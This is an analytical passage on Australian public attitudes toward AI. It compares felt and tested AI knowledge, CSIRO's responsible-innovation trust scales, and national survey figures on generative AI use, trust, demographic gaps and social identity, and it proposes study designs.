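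Bentley's emphasis on felt knowledge and the findings on tested knowledge can hold in the same people. Suppose all the measures are standardised, so that the numbers below act like correlations. People with more tested knowledge feel more knowledgeable (0.4) but find AI less magical (−0.5). Feeling knowledgeable increases receptivity by 0.3, and finding AI magical increases it by 0.4. Tested knowledge then has a total correlation with receptivity of

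(0.4 × 0.3) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08

Felt knowledge has its own effect of 0.3, less a little because people who feel knowledgeable also tend to find AI less magical:

0.3 + (0.4 × −0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22

In this example, which uses invented numbers, feeling knowledgeable about AI goes with being more receptive to it, while scoring higher on a knowledge test goes with being slightly less receptive, even though people who know more also feel that they know more. A researcher who measures only one kind of knowledge therefore shouldn't draw conclusions about the other.

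The kind of task may matter just as much in agriculture. Tully and colleagues give computation and temperature sensing as examples of tasks that don't require distinctly human qualities, and much farm technology does similar work. Their theory predicts that growers who actually know more about such technology would be more willing to use it, not less.

People can't be amazed by AI they haven't noticed. If a music app labelled its recommendations as AI-generated, a listener who had assumed that a person chose the songs might be charmed or unsettled. Researchers could find out which by testing people's knowledge of AI, asking how much they feel they know, and then labelling the AI in an app for a randomly chosen half of them.

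## How the findings compare with national surveys of Australians

Attitudes toward AI may also depend on what people think of its developers. Bentley and colleagues at CSIRO studied a broader version of this question using national surveys about science and technology in general, so the results bear on AI only indirectly.

### The responsible innovation scale

CSIRO surveyed nationally representative samples of Australians in 2021, 2022 and 2024, according to Adams's *Why trust is a key ingredient in scientific innovation* (2025). Bentley, Emma Schleiger, Rod McCrea, Rebecca Coates and Elizabeth Hobman used two waves of national surveys to build a scale of how responsibly the public thinks scientists behave, which was published in 2025. CSIRO's *Advancing responsible innovation* (2024) describes it as the first validated scale of its kind. "Validated" means roughly that the researchers checked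 statistically whether the questions measure what they are supposed to.

The scale has four dimensions, drawn from earlier academic work on responsible innovation. Suppose a team is developing a spray that protects crops from frost. Anticipation means looking for possible harms, such as damage to bees, before farmers buy the spray. Inclusivity means hearing from people outside the team, such as beekeepers. Reflexivity means that the scientists question their own aims and assumptions. Responsiveness means that they change the work if the answers call for it, which a team could fail to do even if it did well on anticipation and inclusivity.

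In the 2021 survey, Australians had modestly favourable views overall of how scientists perform on the four aspects of responsible innovation, according to CSIRO's *Is the Australian public on board with responsible innovation?* They were most favourable about scientists anticipating the effects of their work and less so about scientists engaging broadly with the public. The survey measured perceptions, so a laboratory that consults hundreds of people may not be rated any higher if nobody hears about it.

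Bentley also helped develop a statistical model of trust in research, based on a survey of more than 4,000 Australians. It links trust to scientists' responsiveness to society, research ethics, risk management within institutions and external regulation. CSIRO says the model explains almost 80% of public trust and treats this as a reason for confidence in the findings. But people rated scientists' conduct and their own trust in the same survey. Anyone with a warm view of science will probably rate both highly, which raises the percentage even if neither causes the other. The model shows that the two judgments are closely related, but it does not show whether a laboratory would win trust by becoming more responsive.

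The findings probably don't carry over well to commercial AI, because Australians trust scientists much more than technology companies. In *AI Adoption in Australia*, Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026) report that 68% of survey respondents trusted universities and research institutions at least somewhat to develop or manage generative AI responsibly, while only 43% trusted tech companies. Hoffmann's *Consumer-Perceived Responsible Innovation* (2025) addresses adoption more directly. It uses a separate scale with the same four dimensions to measure how consumers see a product's developers, and draws on the technology acceptance model to test whether these perceptions affect what people adopt and avoid.

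Adams reports that most people in the CSIRO surveys disagreed that science and technology is reducing inequality, a result relevant to Bentley's concern with exclusion. They still generally believed that researchers had good intentions.

### Champions, supporters, moderates and sceptics

In a 2026 paper, Bentley and the same four colleagues divide the Australian public into champions, supporters, moderates and sceptics of responsible innovation. The labels suggest an order from most to least favourable. If the groups differ only in how favourable they are, they are ranges on a single scale, and the least favourable supporter has more in common with the most favourable moderate than with the most favourable supporter.

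A division like this is more useful to researchers if the groups also differ in their pattern of answers. Two people could both give scientists an average of 3 out of 5, one by giving 3 on every dimension and the other by giving 5 for anticipation, 1 for inclusivity and 3 for the remaining two. The average doesn't show the second person's specific complaint, which scientists could address by consulting more widely.

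These groups are also not social identities, since an analyst can class people as sceptics who would never call themselves that. Knowing that someone is sceptical about how scientists behave doesn't help us much in predicting whether they will use a chatbot to plan a holiday.

### Who uses generative AI

For AI itself, the best check on Bentley's account comes from surveys conducted without her. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports on the survey behind the long-running Australian Digital Inclusion Index. The 2024 round had more than 5,500 participants, including people who are offline. Of all participants, 45.6% had recently used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request.

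Herrington and colleagues surveyed 3,577 adults from a consumer panel between 8 and 19 October 2025, in a partnership between the Australian National University and Google. They told people to count only "deliberate use" and to leave out generative AI built into other products. By that definition, 48.6% had used generative AI at least once.

| Group | Digital Inclusion Index, 2024: recently used | ANU survey, October 2025: ever used deliberately |
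|---|---|---|
| All adults | 45.6% | 48.6% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 69.1% | More than 70% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| University degree | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Did not finish high school | 20.6% | 24.5% |

It is a little surprising that the second column isn't much higher, because the ANU survey took place a year later, "ever" covers more people than "recently", and a panel run by an online research firm is likely to miss people who are offline. Leaving out incidental use would lower the figures, though. With so many differences, the three extra points for all adults are very weak evidence of how fast use grew. The gaps between groups are more reliable because they are nearly the same in two quite different surveys.

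Those gaps support Bentley's warning that digital exclusion would extend to AI. So does the difference by location in the ANU survey, where 53.2% of people in capital cities had used generative AI, compared with 39.5% elsewhere. A gap in AI use can also open while the gap in digital ability narrows. According to ADM+S, the digital ability score of people without secondary education rose from 38.5 to 54.4 between 2023 and 2025, a much bigger gain than the national average. Yet only about one in five of those who hadn't finished school had recently used generative AI.

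The two results on gender agree less closely. Women report less digital confidence in Bentley's data, but Herrington and colleagues found no link between gender and having used generative AI. They did find that women were more likely than men to say a lack of training or skills limited their use. So the confidence gap may be real without keeping women from at least trying the technology.

People who speak a language other than English at home are the other exception. They can face extra obstacles with services designed for English speakers, but 58.1% of them had recently used generative AI, compared with 40.5% of those who speak only English. Hegarty and colleagues suggest that this may reflect improvements in translation. If so, perceived usefulness explains the result better than exclusion does, because someone who struggles with official letters in English has an extra reason to try a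 chatbot.

### Use without trust

Many Australians use AI but remain wary of it, which suggests that familiarity does not make people accept it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, found that half of Australians use AI regularly, but only 36% are willing to trust it and 49% accept its use in society. At least 14% of Australians must therefore be regular users who are unwilling to trust it, and the true share could be much larger. Only 30% think the benefits outweigh the risks, the lowest figure of any country in the study.

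This half of the population differs from the half in the ANU survey. "Use regularly" describes a habit and covers AI in general, while "have used" includes anyone who has tried generative AI even once. Among the ANU survey's users, 48.2% used generative AI less than once a week, a figure that seems to refer to use at home. The other 51.8% make up about 25% of all adults (0.486 × 0.518).

National averages can't show whether people who use AI are more accepting of it than people who don't. That is the best reply to the problem the Melbourne figures pose for the simplest version of the familiarity idea, in which people come to trust AI as they get used to using it. Herrington and colleagues compared the two groups and found that 54.7% of people who had used generative AI viewed it positively, compared with 18.7% of those who hadn't. Since 48.6% of adults had used it, about 36% of all adults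 viewed it positively (0.486 × 54.7 + 0.514 × 18.7). So even when half of a country's people use AI, only a minority may feel positive about it, although users are almost three times as likely as non-users to feel that way.

Viewing AI positively isn't the same as trusting it, so the matching 36% is a coincidence. But the calculation shows why low trust across the country doesn't refute the claim that people familiar with AI are more positive about it.

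The survey also doesn't show that using AI made people view it more positively. People who already liked generative AI may have been quicker to try it. If 73% of people with a positive view had used it and 35% of everyone else had, the survey would have found the same gap even if nobody had ever changed their mind. There is some direct evidence for this explanation. Among people who hadn't used generative AI, 75.8% of those who viewed it positively expected to start within a year, compared with 26.5% of those who viewed it negatively. The difference is large, although people who expect to start may not do so. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they first use AI.

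Familiarity might also affect only some parts of trust. In the Melbourne study, 54% of Australians believed that AI systems are technically competent and helpful, but only 41% saw them as safe and secure. Someone who uses a chatbot for a few months can learn how well it writes emails, but can't learn from using it what the company does with those emails. In the ANU survey, concern about personal data was the most common limit on people's use of generative AI, and about two-thirds agreed that it held them back.

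Some people also use AI because they feel they have to. Gillespie and colleagues found that 41% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. For someone in that position, regular use is weak evidence of acceptance. Experience can also give people good reasons to distrust AI, since 59% of employees who use it reported having made mistakes in their work because of it.

However, people's behaviour can be more trusting than their answers. In the same study, 57% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy. A worker who says he doesn't trust AI but forwards its summary unread is still trusting it in practice, which is what matters to the person who receives the summary. At least some of the people in these surveys who use AI but say they don't trust it probably rely on it in this way.

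Bentley's 2024 study found that the link between everyday AI experience and attitudes depends on digital confidence, so she would not expect familiarity to affect everyone's acceptance of AI in the same way. The Melbourne and ANU averages do not test this. Hegarty and colleagues measured digital ability and AI use in the same people, so a later round of their survey could begin to test it by adding questions about attitudes.

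### Social identity or demographic differences

None of the group differences in these surveys, or in Bentley's findings on who feels digitally confident, comes from a question about how strongly people identify with their group. The differences are good evidence that social position matters, but they don't yet show that social identity does too.

The gender gap in views of generative AI shows how hard it is to separate the effects of identity and experience. Women were less positive than men in the ANU survey, but the difference disappeared once Herrington and colleagues took account of interest in emerging technology, which 61.5% of men and 44.2% of women reported. Gender may still matter. If some women lose interest because they have learned to see technology as a male pursuit, identity affects their views by lowering their interest, and an analysis that holds interest constant removes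 that effect. But the survey results would look the same if women were less interested because their jobs gave them less to do with new technology.

The most suggestive result is the difference between voters of different parties. In the ANU survey, 74.2% of Labor voters trusted the Australian government to develop or manage generative AI responsibly, compared with 44.6% of Liberal voters and 35.3% of those who voted outside the Labor, Liberal and Greens parties. Age, education and location don't account for the differences. Party loyalty is a plausible social identity, but Labor was in government at the time, so its voters may simply have trusted the government they chose. People also vote for parties they feel no attachment to. A similar gap in willingness to use AI would be stronger evidence that identity shapes attitudes toward AI.

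The ANU survey also included an experiment that comes close to testing group membership. Respondents imagined reading a partly AI-generated document by an author whose name signalled a gender and an ethnic background. Herrington and colleagues randomly varied the name, the author's age and profession, how much of the text AI had produced, and whether the respondent had known the author for years or never met them. People were more accepting of AI use by someone they supposedly knew, but the gender and ethnicity signalled by the name made no difference.

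That doesn't rule out an effect of social identity, since social identity theory predicts that people will be more lenient toward members of their own group. If women had been five points more accepting of a female author than a male one, and men five points less, the average effect of the author's gender would have been about zero. A relevant test would compare respondents who share the author's group with those who don't, and preferably measure how much the group means to them.

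Bentley has the background to test this directly. The University of Queensland lists her as a co-author of a 2026 study that adapts social identity mapping for adolescents recovering from substance use. In this technique, people chart the groups they belong to and how important each one is. A survey on AI could use the same technique or a few simple ratings of how strongly people identify with a group. It would also have to ask whether people think members of their group use AI, because identifying strongly as a nurse should make someone warier of AI only if she believes that nurses are wary of it. And it would need good measures of income, work and practice with technology to rule out the more ordinary explanations.

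An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the women in a survey accurate information about how many women use AI, and the other half information on an unrelated topic. If identity shapes attitudes toward AI, the information about women's use should change attitudes more among women who identify strongly as women. If it changes attitudes equally among all the women who receive it, they may just have learned that AI is more useful than they thought.

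Such a test needs many people. A survey the size of ANU's would include about 1,800 women, or roughly 450 in each of the four groups (strong or weak identification, with relevant or unrelated information). If the outcome were the percentage with a positive view of AI, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be about 9 percentage points. With Bentley's 2024 sample of 303 people, it would be about 32 points.
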